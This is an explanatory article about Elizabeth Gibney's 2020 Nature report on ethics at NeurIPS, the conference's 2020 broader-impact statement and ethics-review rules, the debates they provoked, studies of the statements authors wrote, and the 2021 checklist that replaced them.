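# Elizabeth Gibney's 2020 Nature article on ethics at NeurIPS, and the broader-impact rule that followed

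## The January 2020 article and the debate it entered

*The battle for ethical AI at the world's biggest machine-learning conference* is an article by Elizabeth Gibney, a reporter for the science journal Nature, which published it online on 24 January 2020 (volume 577, page 609). The title refers to the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), an annual meeting where researchers present new work on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. The conference had last met six weeks earlier, in Vancouver.

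According to the summary line of Gibney (2020), bias and the prospect of harm to society increasingly plague AI research, "but it's not clear who should be on the lookout for these problems". This account of the article is based on its published record, not its full text.

About four weeks later, NeurIPS told authors in its 2020 call for papers to state the broader impact of their work on society. The technology news site VentureBeat (2020) reported on 24 February that the change had been made the week before. Gibney's article therefore predates the rule. Nature covered the rule's first year in a separate news item in December 2020 (volume 589, pages 12–13).

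### How a paper gets into NeurIPS

In machine learning, the leading conferences play much of the role that journals play in other sciences, and a paper at NeurIPS can make a career. *Impressions from NeurIPS 2019 in Vancouver* (Coadou and Ishida, 2020) reported that the conference received 9,185 submissions that year, kept 6,743 after a first filtering, and accepted 1,428. The 4,543 reviewers wrote more than 20,000 reviews, or about three for each paper that passed the filter. The conference accepted 21% of the filtered papers, or 15.5% of all submissions. AIhub's *NeurIPS continues to grow in size and diversity initiatives* (2019) also gave a rate of 15.5%, presumably calculated from all submissions.

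In peer review, other researchers in the field score each paper and comment on it. The reviewers and authors don't know each other's identities. The authors may respond to the reviews in a rebuttal. An area chair, a more senior researcher, weighs the reviews and the rebuttal and recommends a decision. The program chairs, who run the selection, make the final decision.

*Face Reconstruction from Voice using Generative Adversarial Networks* (Wen, Raj and Singh, 2019) describes an attempt to reconstruct a stranger's face from a voice recording. It used a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one produces images and the other learns to tell them from real ones. The reviews published by NeurIPS are about the paper's technical merit. One reviewer wrote that the task "strains belief" and was pleasantly surprised that it partly worked. Another found the model only incrementally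 new, wanted a baseline for comparison, and suspected that the generated faces matched the speaker's gender and race but reflected little of the speaker's identity. According to the area chair's summary, also published by NeurIPS, the rebuttal moved one reviewer from weak rejection to acceptance, and NeurIPS accepted the paper.

The reviewer treated the suspicion about gender and race as a weakness in the experiment. It could also have opened an ethical discussion, since a system that generates a face of the expected race from a voice may warrant one. The published reviews contain nothing about how people might use the method, and the paper later drew public criticism.

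Authors decided for themselves whether to warn readers. *Speech2Face* (2019), a paper on nearly the same task at another conference that year, has a section on ethical considerations. It describes the work as purely academic but explains that the model cannot recover anyone's true identity, produces only average-looking faces, and reflects correlations in its training data. Nobody seems to have asked Wen and colleagues for anything similar. By 2026, NeurIPS had standard questions on ethics and social impact. *Seeing Speech* (2026), on animating a 3D face from speech, includes answers to them and names deepfakes (convincing fake recordings of real people) as a possible misuse.

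### Why ethics boards miss most of this

Universities already have research ethics committees called institutional review boards, or IRBs, which approve research on human subjects before it begins. Researchers describe the project, assess the risks to participants and propose ways to reduce them. In *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) compared IRBs with the later NeurIPS rule and found that the boards concentrate on direct effects on participants, during or after the research. The boards pay much less attention to what others may later do with the results.

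Most machine-learning research does not go before such a board. A team that trains a face generator on videos already online recruits nobody, so it may have nothing to submit. If it did, the board would mostly ask about the people in the videos, not about how a police force might use the method five years later. IRBs have also been rare in computer science, though Prunkl and colleagues note that they are becoming more common as the field works more with human participants and their data.

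Giving IRBs a wider remit would not obviously help. Prunkl and colleagues cite studies that found high variance between boards even on the narrow matter of risks to participants. IRBs also lack technical expertise, according to earlier work by Macnish and van der Ham cited in *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), a paper on ethics at computer-security conferences.

Networking and security researchers faced the problem well before machine learning researchers did. In 2009 they were debating whether scientists may infiltrate a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Several Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) conferences came to require IRB approval for work with users or their data, and reserved the right to make their own ethical judgement.

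In 2015, the programme committee of SIGCOMM, an ACM networking conference, had to decide whether to publish a study that had measured internet censorship through the browsers of thousands of people around the world, without their knowledge or consent. The committee debated the ethics at length but had no agreed standard to apply. It published the paper with a statement at the top about the ethical controversy. Prunkl and colleagues take this as evidence that a committee's oversight is weaker when its research community has not agreed on norms.

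### The 2018 proposal

Brent Hecht, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, wanted peer review to consider harm to society as well. He and eleven co-authors argued for this in a blog post of 29 March 2018 for the ACM's Future of Computing Academy, a group of younger researchers. The text is also available as Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021), *It's Time to Do Something*.

Hecht and colleagues complained that computer scientists advertise the benefits of their work and leave out the harms. Someone who automates part of a job, for example, writes about sparing people tedious tasks but doesn't mention the people who may lose the job. They compared this to a medical profession that wrote about what treatments cure and never about side effects. They wanted reviewers to insist that every paper and grant proposal discuss reasonably foreseeable negative effects as well as positive ones,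 with citations for both.

As a first threshold for what counts as reasonable, they suggested that authors address any relevant harm that had already received significant media coverage. This is deliberately lenient. It is also a little backwards, because it misses harms that only a specialist could have foreseen.

Gibney (2018), in *The ethics of computer science*, interviewed Hecht about the plan that July, eighteen months before the article on NeurIPS, and described it as requiring papers to disclose their effects or be rejected. The threat in the blog post is narrower than that may sound, because Hecht and colleagues would still publish a paper that everyone agreed would do more harm than good. Reviewers would reject a paper that misrepresented its effects, such as a study that predicts illness from people's social media behaviour and praises early diagnosis without mentioning the tracking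 involved. Hecht and colleagues were tougher on grant proposals, because they thought taxpayers shouldn't fund research likely to hurt them. They were toughest on researchers who kept choosing antisocial projects, and thought these people should find it as hard to get a job or tenure as plagiarists do.

Hecht and colleagues expected authors to object that nobody can predict how others will use a technology. They answered that authors already make such predictions when they promise benefits, so honesty requires them to predict harms too. This argument works well against a paper that promises to save lives, but it has less force against a mathematical result about how fast an algorithm converges, which may come with no promised benefits. Hecht and colleagues also expected some authors to paste in boilerplate, and thought even that was better than saying nothing.

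The proposal had critics, including Williams and Gilbert (2019) in *Cyborg Perspectives on Computing Research Reform*, but indifference may have been the larger obstacle. Hecht said in Quartz's *Computer scientists will enforce rules for AI ethics* that responsible AI "is a sideshow for most institutions". NeurIPS held a workshop on the subject from 2018 onwards, as Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues recount in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, but uninterested researchers could skip it.

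### Vancouver, December 2019

About 13,000 people attended the 2019 NeurIPS meeting, 40% more than the year before. VentureBeat's *NeurIPS proves machine learning at scale is hard* (2019) reports that 4,200 of them queued to register on a day when organisers expected 400. Many came to recruit or to find a job. Kahn's *The emerging disconnect between business and academic interests in A.I.* (2019) describes back-to-back job interviews by day and company parties by night, at what was still mainly an academic conference.

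Celeste Kidd, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the opening keynote. Many in the audience built the algorithms that push content online, or soon would. "There's no such thing as a neutral platform," Kidd told them, according to a press report quoted in *The AI Community Needs to Take Responsibility for its Technology*, and she added that these algorithms have profound effects on what people believe.

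On Thursday 12 December the conference's board took questions at an open forum, NeurIPS's *Town Hall and Business Meeting* (2019). Someone asked why the National Security Agency, a US intelligence agency, had a booth. The conference had no rule for excluding particular exhibitors, but organisers were considering one. They also suggested that authors might have to report the carbon emissions from the electricity used to train their models. Of all the harms under discussion, this was probably the easiest to ask about, because online calculators can estimate emissions from hardware and running time, while no similar calculator exists for misinformation. The 2020 call for papers did not include this requirement.

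A workshop on climate change the same week discussed what researchers reward. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, said in VentureBeat's *AI experts urge machine learning researchers to tackle climate change* (2019) that the field uses "the wrong metric" by counting papers, and that researchers should ask what their work contributes to society. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research group, wanted a code of ethics written by AI researchers for AI researchers. He had read the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, to a group of engineers. When he asked how they would now do their jobs differently, almost all of them answered "not at all".

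Other papers besides the faces-from-voices paper also caused unease. Deborah Raji, then a fellow at the AI Now Institute at New York University, told VentureBeat that ethically questionable research had appeared at conferences over the previous year. Raji gave the example of an algorithm that writes comments and could spread misinformation on social media, and thought such papers may have helped prompt the 2020 rule.

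### Who should be on the lookout

Hecht and colleagues put the duty on authors, and reviewers would enforce it. Starting with authors makes sense because they know their method's limits and can often guess where others will apply it. But Prunkl and colleagues point out that computer scientists rarely have any training in predicting social effects, which even social scientists find hard. They compare the demand to asking an ethicist for a statement on which computational methods are feasible.

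Roger Grosse, a machine-learning researcher at the Vector Institute in Toronto, preferred to leave the subject to specialists, and suggested that the conference's corporate sponsors account for their own impact on society. Raji called leaving the judgement to specialists "a misunderstanding of your responsibility as a researcher". Raji argued that companies are so involved in the field that a method can reach the market very quickly, so authors need to think about its uses while they are still writing.

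The companies that deploy a method have the most control over what it does to people. They also have commercial and legal reasons to play down the risks, as Prunkl and colleagues observe, and some authors work for these companies. Liu and colleagues raise the problem of "many hands", where it is hard to say who is to blame for what a system does because many people contributed to it.

By the time a conference reviews a paper, the research is finished and the paper may already be online. But the conference still decides whether to accept it, and authors badly want acceptance, which is why Hecht and colleagues had focused on peer review.

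## The 2020 rules and the arguments over them

NeurIPS introduced two rules in February 2020. One required authors to write a broader-impact statement on the possible good and bad effects of their work on society. The other let the conference send a paper to a separate ethics review and reject it on ethical grounds, however good the science. It helps to consider the rules separately because a good objection to one often doesn't apply to the other.

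### What authors had to write

In NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020), the program chairs required authors to state the potential broader impact of their work, including its ethical aspects and future consequences for society. Authors had to discuss negative outcomes as well as positive ones. The statement went on extra pages after the eight pages of content, so it did not reduce the space for the paper itself. In an announcement quoted by Prunkl and colleagues, the organisers said that researchers should consider "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" as well as useful products.

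In its FAQ, NeurIPS (2020) told authors they could write that a broader-impact discussion was not applicable if their work was very theoretical, or so general that they foresaw no particular application. The exemption for theory is easy to defend, but the one for general work is harder, because a general method often has hundreds of applications. A faster way to train any neural network might qualify, even though it would help a hospital and a censor equally.

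The FAQ also supplied wording for the statements. Theorists could simply state that their work "does not present any foreseeable societal consequence". The FAQ gave everyone else a three-sentence template covering benefits, negative consequences and what might happen if the system failed. For longer statements, NeurIPS referred authors to Hecht and colleagues' 2018 proposal, a guide from the Centre for the Governance of AI, and one paper with an exemplary discussion.

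### How a paper reached the ethics reviewers

The review form covered both rules, according to NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020). Question 11 asked whether the authors had adequately addressed the broader impact of their work, and reviewers could answer yes, no or partially. Question 12 asked whether the paper raised ethical concerns, including methods, applications or data that "create or reinforce unfair bias" or have harm or injury as a primary purpose. A reviewer who answered yes flagged the paper and had to explain why in a few words.

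The flag then went to the area chair, who oversaw about 20 papers. If the area chair shared the concern, reviewers with expertise in both ethics and machine learning would examine the paper. Under NeurIPS's *AC & SAC Guidelines* (2020), area chairs made initial decisions as usual with senior area chairs, who each supervised about seven area chairs. The senior area chairs and program chairs then settled the final list in September.

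The ethics experts saw only the papers that technical reviewers had flagged and an area chair had forwarded. The two named grounds for concern were also rather narrow. An accurate surveillance tool that works equally well on everybody fits neither very well, although reviewers could still flag it because the wording was "includes".

### Where the official accounts conflict

The call for papers allowed NeurIPS to reject a paper for ethical reasons "regardless of scientific quality or contribution". That sentence was in the call by 24 February, when Ofer (2020) copied it out in *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*. But in its FAQ, NeurIPS said it could not reject a submission solely on the basis of the broader-impact section.

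The two rules can be reconciled, because NeurIPS could reject a paper for what the research did but not for how badly its authors described the effects. In practice the distinction was less clear, because the chairs later made the acceptance of some papers conditional on a rewritten statement. An author who refused would presumably have had the paper rejected.

The other conflict is about timing. Michael Littman, the conference's communications chair, told VentureBeat in February that the statements would appear only in the final versions of papers, to protect anonymous review. But the FAQ instructions were to include the section in the submission, and reviewers could hardly have answered question 11 without it. The plan may have changed after February. Littman may also have been thinking of the funding disclosure, another new requirement. The call did reserve that for final versions, and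 it could reveal an author's identity much more easily than an impact statement. The timing matters because a statement that reviewers don't see can't affect their decision, and authors can put off thinking about it until after they submit the paper.

Littman also said reviewers and area chairs would assess papers only on their technical contributions. The guidelines included an instruction for reviewers to keep their score independent of the ethics flag, but no such instruction about the adequacy of the broader-impact statement.

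Authors were confused too. In *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) surveyed 50 researchers, about three quarters of whom had submitted papers that year. More than 75% of the submitters believed nobody had considered the statements at all, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge them. The sample was small, and recruitment through mailing lists, Slack channels and social media may have over-represented people with strong feelings about the rule.

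### Grosse, Redmon and Raji on the statement

The argument started on Twitter almost as soon as NeurIPS announced the rules. Maria Skoularidou, a doctoral student at Cambridge, suggested that writing a statement might make some authors realise their work wasn't worth submitting. Roger Grosse asked for an example of a paper that someone should hold back for this reason. Joseph Redmon replied that he had stopped doing computer vision research altogether because of ethical concerns, as Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020) recounts.

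Redmon had created YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a widely admired system that detects objects in images in real time. Redmon had since given up computer vision research, explaining in a tweet that "the military applications and privacy concerns eventually became impossible to ignore" (reproduced in The Decoder's *Well-known AI researcher quits*).

Grosse answered that such predictions were difficult and best left to specialists. Redmon thought it "a really bad argument" that researchers needn't consider their impact because doing so is hard and other people can do it for them.

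Grosse also told VentureBeat that the rule would "lead to trivialization of important issues". Someone can agree with Redmon that researchers have a duty to think about harm and still expect a compulsory paragraph by untrained authors to make the subject look easy. The survey gives this worry some support. One respondent told Abuhamad and Rheault, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." The vast majority of respondents had spent less than two hours on the statement, and 84% of submitters had written it without help from anyone outside the team.

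Deborah Raji thought that judging impact was part of a researcher's job, and took the lack of training as a reason to start. Raji said that their own education had offered hardly any vocabulary for these questions, and that this was why people were "freaking out a little bit". Raji also said that other fields do many things that machine learning doesn't. A month earlier, Raji and several co-authors had published a framework for auditing AI systems inside companies. It borrowed from aviation and drug testing.

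Raji argued that the statement would force researchers to take time to reflect. This is a modest claim, and it can hold even if many of the statements are bad, since an author may learn something from writing a poor one. Some of the survey's respondents valued the exercise for this reason. The argument fails for authors who take no time, such as the one who admitted to not having been "particularly rigorous about it".

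Redmon's example is awkward for both sides. It shows that a researcher can change course after thinking about how the work might be used, which is what Skoularidou hoped for. But Redmon did so without any rule, after seeing what others did with a finished system. Kevin Zakka, a master's student at Stanford, objected that Redmon could have stayed and used a respected position to raise awareness, and others suggested sticking to a field like medical imaging. Redmon believed that facial recognition would not get developed if enough researchers considered the risks, but one departure falls far short of that.

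By 2026 Redmon had returned to computer vision, working at the research institute Ai2 on models that analyse observations of the Earth for environmental and humanitarian groups. This is close to the medical-imaging suggestion, because he still uses the same techniques but chooses what they are used for.

Grosse's proposal that corporate sponsors report on their own impact got less attention, but it addressed a real gap. The rules required researchers to disclose their funding and account for their work's effects on society, but nobody had to report how a sponsor's products affected people. In December, the Washington Post reported that Huawei was thought to be working on a "Uighur alarm", which would let the Chinese authorities track members of a Muslim minority. Huawei was a platinum sponsor of NeurIPS. A conference spokesperson told VentureBeat that NeurIPS was forming a committee to decide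 how to vet sponsors.

### What the first ethics review decided

The program chairs appointed an ethics advisor, Iason Gabriel of DeepMind, and invited 22 ethics reviewers with expertise in areas such as AI policy and fairness. The chairs reported the results that autumn, in a passage that Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021) quotes. Thirteen papers went to the ethics reviewers. The conference rejected four of them on ethical grounds and accepted seven on the condition that their authors make required changes. The passage doesn't give the outcome for the other two, which presumably were accepted without conditions.

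Some of the seven needed a thorough revision of the broader-impact section, with a clearer discussion of risks and how to reduce them. Others needed changes to the research itself, such as removing a problematic dataset. Area chairs would check the final versions.

The chairs sent the experts only flagged papers with strong technical reviews, since flagged papers with weak reviews were heading for rejection anyway. The thirteen papers they sent, between one and two in every thousand submissions, therefore don't include every paper that worried reviewers. The four rejections are more significant than they look, because those papers would probably have been accepted otherwise.

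Littman had said in February that acceptance would depend on a positive assessment from the ethics reviewers, which sounds like a veto. But according to the chairs, the original technical reviewers, the area chair, the senior area chair and the program chairs also took part in the assessment before the four rejections. The chairs called the review a success and praised the quality of the experts' work.

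The blogger at Computational Complexity, who had once proposed an ethics board for theoretical computer science, was less sure. Outsiders who hadn't seen the process couldn't tell what criteria were used to reject the four papers. The papers might have violated professional ethics or relied on biased data. But the blogger wrote that there is "a fine line" between rejecting papers for those reasons and rejecting them because you dislike their results or research questions.

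### Domingos and Chowdhury on the review

Pedro Domingos, a retired computer scientist at the University of Washington and the author of *The Master Algorithm*, made a harsher version of this objection in December 2020. He was alarmed that NeurIPS was rejecting papers after ethics reviews. "How do we guard against ideological biases in such reviews?" he asked in a tweet reported by the news site GeekWire. He also questioned whether a scientific conference should police the ethics of technical papers at all.

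Rumman Chowdhury, the founder of the company Parity and a former head of responsible AI at Accenture, replied that people like Domingos lacked the humility to admit they had no skills in qualitative work. "Qualitative methods have rigor," she wrote. "Ethical assessment can be generalizable and sustainable."

Chowdhury's reply shows at most that a fair ethics review is possible. Outsiders could not check whether NeurIPS had run one in 2020, because the call gave the criteria in one sentence and the reasons for the four rejections were not public. Domingos pointed to no paper that the conference had rejected for its politics. A purge is unlikely because there were so few rejections and many people were involved in each, although involving more people would not correct a bias they all shared.

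Later that month, Domingos extended his attack to the broader-impact statement in *We must stop militant liberals from politicizing artificial intelligence* (Domingos, 2020). He described algorithms as "mathematically incapable of bias" and complained that NeurIPS had subjected papers to an ethics board. In the article, which The Spectator Australia (2020) also ran, he objected that even a paper on speeding up an algorithm now needed a section on its social goods and evils.

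This part of the case is weaker, because a researcher with a general speed-up could probably have used the FAQ's exemption and written one sentence, and the ethics reviewers saw only thirteen papers. The premise about bias is also wrong, because a program that learns from biased decisions can reproduce them even if its mathematics is correct. Nathan Colaner, who teaches AI ethics at Seattle University, told GeekWire that there was no legitimate debate left about whether algorithms are neutral, though it was still unclear whether their bias is worse than human bias.

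The worry about ideology doesn't depend on that premise. It applies to the ethics review, which can keep authors out of the conference, rather than to the impact statement, where they are free to argue that their work does no harm. Grosse's objection about expertise applies to the statement, because it asks authors to predict social effects. Ethics review gives part of the judgement to specialists, which is roughly what Grosse had wanted.

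The exchange soon moved on to the conference's change of name and AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. Domingos's old department publicly objected to the use of the word "deranged", and Domingos accused it of "cowering before the Twitter mob". Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, said it was "absolutely essential" to consider the ethical impact of research, but agreed with Domingos about online attacks and the refusal to allow a free exchange of ideas.

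### Prunkl and colleagues' analysis

Besides IRBs, Prunkl and colleagues compared the new rule with conference committees and research funders. The differences they found are mostly about scope and timing:

| | Research covered | Effects considered | Good or bad effects | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS statement | All but very theoretical work | The research and its later uses | Both | After the research |
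| IRBs | Work on human subjects | The research itself | Both | Before the research |
| Some ACM conferences | Varies | The research itself | Both | After the research |
| Research funders | All | The research and its later uses | Mainly good | Before the research |

Only NeurIPS both asked about later uses of the research and required researchers to discuss harmful ones. Funders such as the US National Science Foundation ask applicants how a project will benefit society, which gives applicants little reason to mention harm. But funders, like IRBs, review a project while it can still change.

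In one experiment, a British research council asked nanoscientists applying for grants to list any environmental, health or social risks and any ethical concerns. Very few mentioned effects on the environment, and none mentioned future effects on society. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety. In interviews, they said that they lacked guidance and felt "out of their depth". The applicants who went further had brought in specialists from other disciplines. Prunkl and colleagues conclude that researchers need training and outside help, which supports Grosse's diagnosis without ruling out Raji's remedy.

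They feared that authors would write shallow or misleading statements, and that these would do harm. A reader who sees a section on risks may assume that somebody has looked for them properly, and so feel safer. A separate section may also teach researchers to treat ethics as a formality to complete at the end. The UK's research funding body had dropped its separate impact section, "Pathways to Impact", because it wanted applicants to build impact into the project plan.

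These problems all concern the statement, but polarisation, which Prunkl and colleagues also feared, applies to both rules. They thought that researchers might split along political or institutional lines, or according to who had the resources to do the job well. The rejections set off the December quarrel, which was already a good example of a political split. The statement had also irritated people, and one reader of Ofer's post in February called it "wokeness gone wild".

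They recommend first that the organisers state the purpose of the statements, publish how reviewers assess them, and set benchmarks. NeurIPS had never made clear whether it wanted the statements to raise awareness, predict harm, catch unethical papers or do something else, so nobody could tell whether the rule was working. These changes would also partly answer Domingos, because an author who knows the standard can complain when a reviewer departs from it.

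They proposed giving authors examples, workshops and access to a pool of ethicists willing to give feedback. Among Abuhamad and Rheault's respondents, 92% said that examples would have helped them most. Prunkl and colleagues warned, however, that guidance can be too prescriptive and produce boilerplate. NeurIPS had arguably given too little advice on how to think about effects, while being too prescriptive about reporting them by supplying ready-made sentences.

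They also wanted authors to have something to gain, such as prizes for good statements or citations from other papers. Their strongest suggestion was to make the statement count in peer review, possibly to the point of rejecting papers with unsatisfactory ones. This would give busy authors a reason to take it seriously, but it would also break the promise in the FAQ and expose every paper with a statement to the kind of judgement that Domingos objected to when it was applied to thirteen papers. Prunkl and colleagues recognised part of the difficulty, which was that reviewers would need to be qualified for the task and the review system was already under strain, with more than 11,000 submissions in 2020. They thought that NeurIPS should keep the requirement only if its benefits outweighed its drawbacks, and asked the conference to collect and publish the data needed to judge this.

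## What authors wrote, and why the separate statement was dropped

NeurIPS published the 2020 broader-impact statements along with the accepted papers, so outsiders could check whether they were as shallow as Prunkl and colleagues had feared. For *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues downloaded all 1,898 papers from the conference's website, converted the PDFs into searchable text, and extracted the impact section of each. They also recorded where each paper's authors worked and which subject area those authors had chosen for it.

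### How much authors wrote

The statements had a mean length of 169 words, or about seven sentences, and a median of 138. The example NeurIPS had offered authors was somewhat longer, at 191 words. The shortest statements were just "Not applicable".

To count the authors who had opted out like this, Ashurst and colleagues assumed that anyone who wrote more than 60 words had made an attempt. They read and labelled the other 361 statements. This was often difficult, because some authors implied that a statement was not applicable but then mentioned real-world applications. They counted 185 opt-outs, or 10% of all papers. Of these, 45 came from 74 statements they considered ambiguous, so a stricter or looser reading would have given a figure between 7% and 11%. The 60-word rule could also have missed some opt-outs, since an author can use more than 60 words to explain that the work has no effect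 on society.

The differences between fields were much larger than that uncertainty:

| Subject area | Papers | Opted out | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 25% | 117 words |
| Optimization | 125 | 24% | 118 words |
| Applications | 283 | 2% | 203 words |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% | 211 words |

More surprisingly, three quarters of the theorists wrote something even though NeurIPS had excused very theoretical work. Among the applied papers, statements averaged 265 words in health but only 166 in computer vision, the field Redmon had left.

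*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and won one of the conference's best-paper awards, had the longest statement, at 4,337 words. The statement covers misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. Some of the paper's 31 authors worked mainly on this analysis, but a smaller team may have nobody to spare for it.

In the published version of their study, Ashurst and colleagues reassured the researchers in their dataset that statement lengths "do not reveal anything about content or quality". That is almost right, though a two-word statement plainly contains no discussion of harm. One sentence may be enough for a proof about convergence, and 200 words can be all generalities. The counts also don't measure how long an author thought before writing, and time to reflect was the benefit Raji had hoped for.

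The dataset also leaves out rejected papers, which made up about four fifths of that year's full submissions, so nobody can tell from it whether weaker papers had weaker statements. The missing papers include the four that the chairs rejected on ethical grounds, whose statements might have been the most interesting. The statements in the dataset are final versions, including those that authors had to rewrite as a condition of acceptance.

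### What they wrote about

Ashurst and colleagues compared the discussion of positive and negative impacts by counting synonyms of "positive" and "negative", using a database that groups English words by meaning. The average statement had 4.6 positive terms and 3.6 negative ones. Synonyms of "strength" outnumbered synonyms of "limitation" by about two to one. The researchers call this method a crude proxy because it misses implied benefits, such as a use in healthcare, which an author probably means as a benefit. The call for papers had also asked for positive and negative outcomes, so some authors may have picked up both words from the instructions.

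Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos read a sample of 300 statements. They used thematic analysis, which groups recurring ideas in texts into themes, to study which effects authors mentioned, how specific and how certain the authors were, and what they suggested doing about harm. According to a summary by Ashurst and colleagues, 24% of the sample dealt with bias, 21% with robustness and reliability, and 19% with privacy. The environment and interpretability (whether people can understand how a model reaches its output) came up in 10% each, and labour in 6%. The labour figure is low for a field that automates work. Hecht and colleagues had used the omission of labour effects as an example in 2018.

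Some authors in the sample left out negative effects, mentioned them only briefly or declared that there were none. Others wrote about effects on their own technical field but not on society. Ashurst and colleagues found similarly thin passages in the full collection. One team anticipated no effects beyond those "well understood by now", and another wrote that its method "brings risk" but did not elaborate. In *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024), Jessica Hullman called many of the statements "fairly vacuous". Authors would mention privacy or fairness without engaging with the existing research on either.

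Part of the trouble was that authors understood the task differently. Some described only benefits, perhaps because funders usually ask for those in impact sections. Some considered only harms that their own paper newly introduced, or only effects in the next six months or so. A few wrote about reproducibility (whether other researchers could repeat their results), a worthwhile but separate subject.

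### What authors thought of the task

The survey by Abuhamad and Rheault helps explain the results. Most of its 50 respondents were academics, and graduate students were the largest group. The researchers did not check how closely the respondents resembled NeurIPS authors as a whole.

Just under half of the people who submitted papers spent less than an hour on the statement, and almost half said the task was not challenging. About 43% were confident that their statement met the requirement, although the standard was unclear. Most of those who spent under an hour still got their papers accepted, so authors who notice this have little reason to spend longer next time.

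Despite the respondent's joke about writing fiction, Abuhamad and Rheault found a general feeling that the assessment mattered, along with uncertainty about who should do it and how. When they asked whether "broader impact" was the right way to frame the requirement, 56% disagreed and 44% agreed, though a person can dislike the framing and still want authors to think about harm. Postdoctoral and mid-career researchers liked the framing more than students and senior researchers did.

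One respondent expected the statements to become "pro forma with time", because authors could look at previous years' papers for inspiration. But examples were also the help that respondents wanted most.

### The 2021 checklist

The 2021 program chairs dropped the separate section. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021), published on 26 March, they said they had considered authors' feedback from the conference's 2020 survey, similar efforts in other communities, conversations with researchers who had thought hard about the subject, and the discussions at a NeurIPS workshop on broader impacts. *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research* (Campbell, 2021) describes the workshop as a full day made up mostly of panels, with impact statements among the topics. Abuhamad and Rheault's survey was one of the workshop's papers.

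The chairs concluded that authors wanted "more guidance" on how to do research responsibly and "more flexibility" in how to discuss it. They gave no survey figures, so it is hard to know how many authors wanted either and how many wanted the section gone. Ashurst and colleagues, whose own counts came out after the decision, think hostility to the rule may have contributed.

The new paper checklist covered reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and societal impact. Its question on harm was "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Authors could answer yes, no or not applicable, add a short justification, and point to the relevant part of the paper. Beygelzimer and colleagues said a "no" was acceptable in some cases and was not grounds for rejection. By 2023, as Hullman quotes it, the question began "If appropriate for the scope and focus of your paper",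 which made it even easier to skip.

For example, a team with a new method for generating faces had eight pages in 2020 for the method and experiments. It also had to write a separate section on the method's good and bad effects, which could be any length because it did not count towards the page limit. In 2021, such a team could discuss deepfakes in the introduction, in the conclusion or nowhere. Any discussion in the paper counted towards the limit, which the chairs had raised to nine pages.

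The chairs encouraged authors to use the extra space to discuss societal impact, but authors could instead add another experiment, which is more likely to persuade a technical reviewer. A discussion as long as the GPT-3 paper's would have filled most of the nine pages. The checklist itself was compulsory and did not count towards the page limit. It came after the references in the submission, where reviewers would see it, but authors could leave it out of the published paper.

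The new rules did fix some defects. Asking about negative effects gave authors less encouragement to promote their work. Beygelzimer and colleagues also promised to tell reviewers to reward authors for being open about harm. In 2020, an honest author could not be sure whether openness would help or hurt. The conference also published ethics guidelines that gave authors specific points to consider, such as whether a method could directly facilitate injury or cause serious environmental damage. *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines* (Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2021) describes them as a response to requests for more structure, including those from Nanayakkara's team and from Prunkl and colleagues.

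### What happened when the section became optional

Liu and colleagues searched the 2021 papers for phrases such as "broader impact" and "negative impact", and found a discussion of societal impact in 768 of them (32.9%). Ashurst and colleagues counted more than an opt-out in 90% of the 2020 papers.

A search like this can miss authors who discuss harm in other words. To check for this, Liu and colleagues read twelve of the 1,566 papers without a match and found no such discussion. But twelve is a small sample. If one in ten of the unmatched papers had discussed societal impact, a sample of that size would still have included none of them more than a quarter of the time. Even at that rate, the overall share would have been only about 40%, so the fall would still have been large.

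Statements in the main text had a median length of 113 words, down from 136 or 138 in 2020, depending on whose count one uses. They were shorter even though the authors who kept writing them might be expected to be more committed, and so to write longer and better ones. The page limit may account for some of the drop.

The content was not obviously better either. Liu and colleagues closely read a random sample of 231 statements. Although the question was about negative effects, authors discussed positive ones in 36% of the statements, and some discussed only those. Authors proposed a way to reduce harm in 11% of statements, and had put one into practice in only five. One of those five teams described the environmental harm of training large models and offered its own more efficient algorithm as the remedy, which it would probably have proposed anyway. Another team warned that its algorithm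 could help someone identify minorities and discriminate against them. Its solution was to ensure that the method "cannot be used for any purpose that may have negative social impacts".

Many authors placed the problem outside their own work. They wrote about malicious users (14%) or warned against using the method where it was not suited (18%). Others left the matter to practitioners or future research, or argued that their whole subfield had the same problem. Some of this is fair, since a researcher who improves clustering, a way of sorting data into groups, did not create its privacy problems. But if everyone in the subfield makes this argument, nobody deals with those problems. Liu and colleagues suggest that writing such statements may strengthen researchers' belief that harm is outside their control.

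The ethics reviews seem to have prompted authors to say more. Liu and colleagues read 96 reviews of 50 papers, including every accepted paper that went through ethics review. The reviews of 215 rejected papers were not public. About 70% of the reviews raised matters such as bias, surveillance or questionable datasets, and 22% raised policy problems such as missing details of IRB approval. Reviewers asked authors to add something in two thirds of the reviews and to remove something in only 6%.

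Authors replied to 56 of the reviews, and each time they were open to at least some of the suggestions. One team agreed to replace Tiny Images, a dataset that its creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons, and explained that it had used the data only because an earlier paper had. This changed the research itself, which few impact statements seem to have done. But these authors were still waiting for a decision on their papers, so they had good reason to agree. Ethics review also covers only the papers that somebody flags, unlike the 2020 statement, which applied to everybody.

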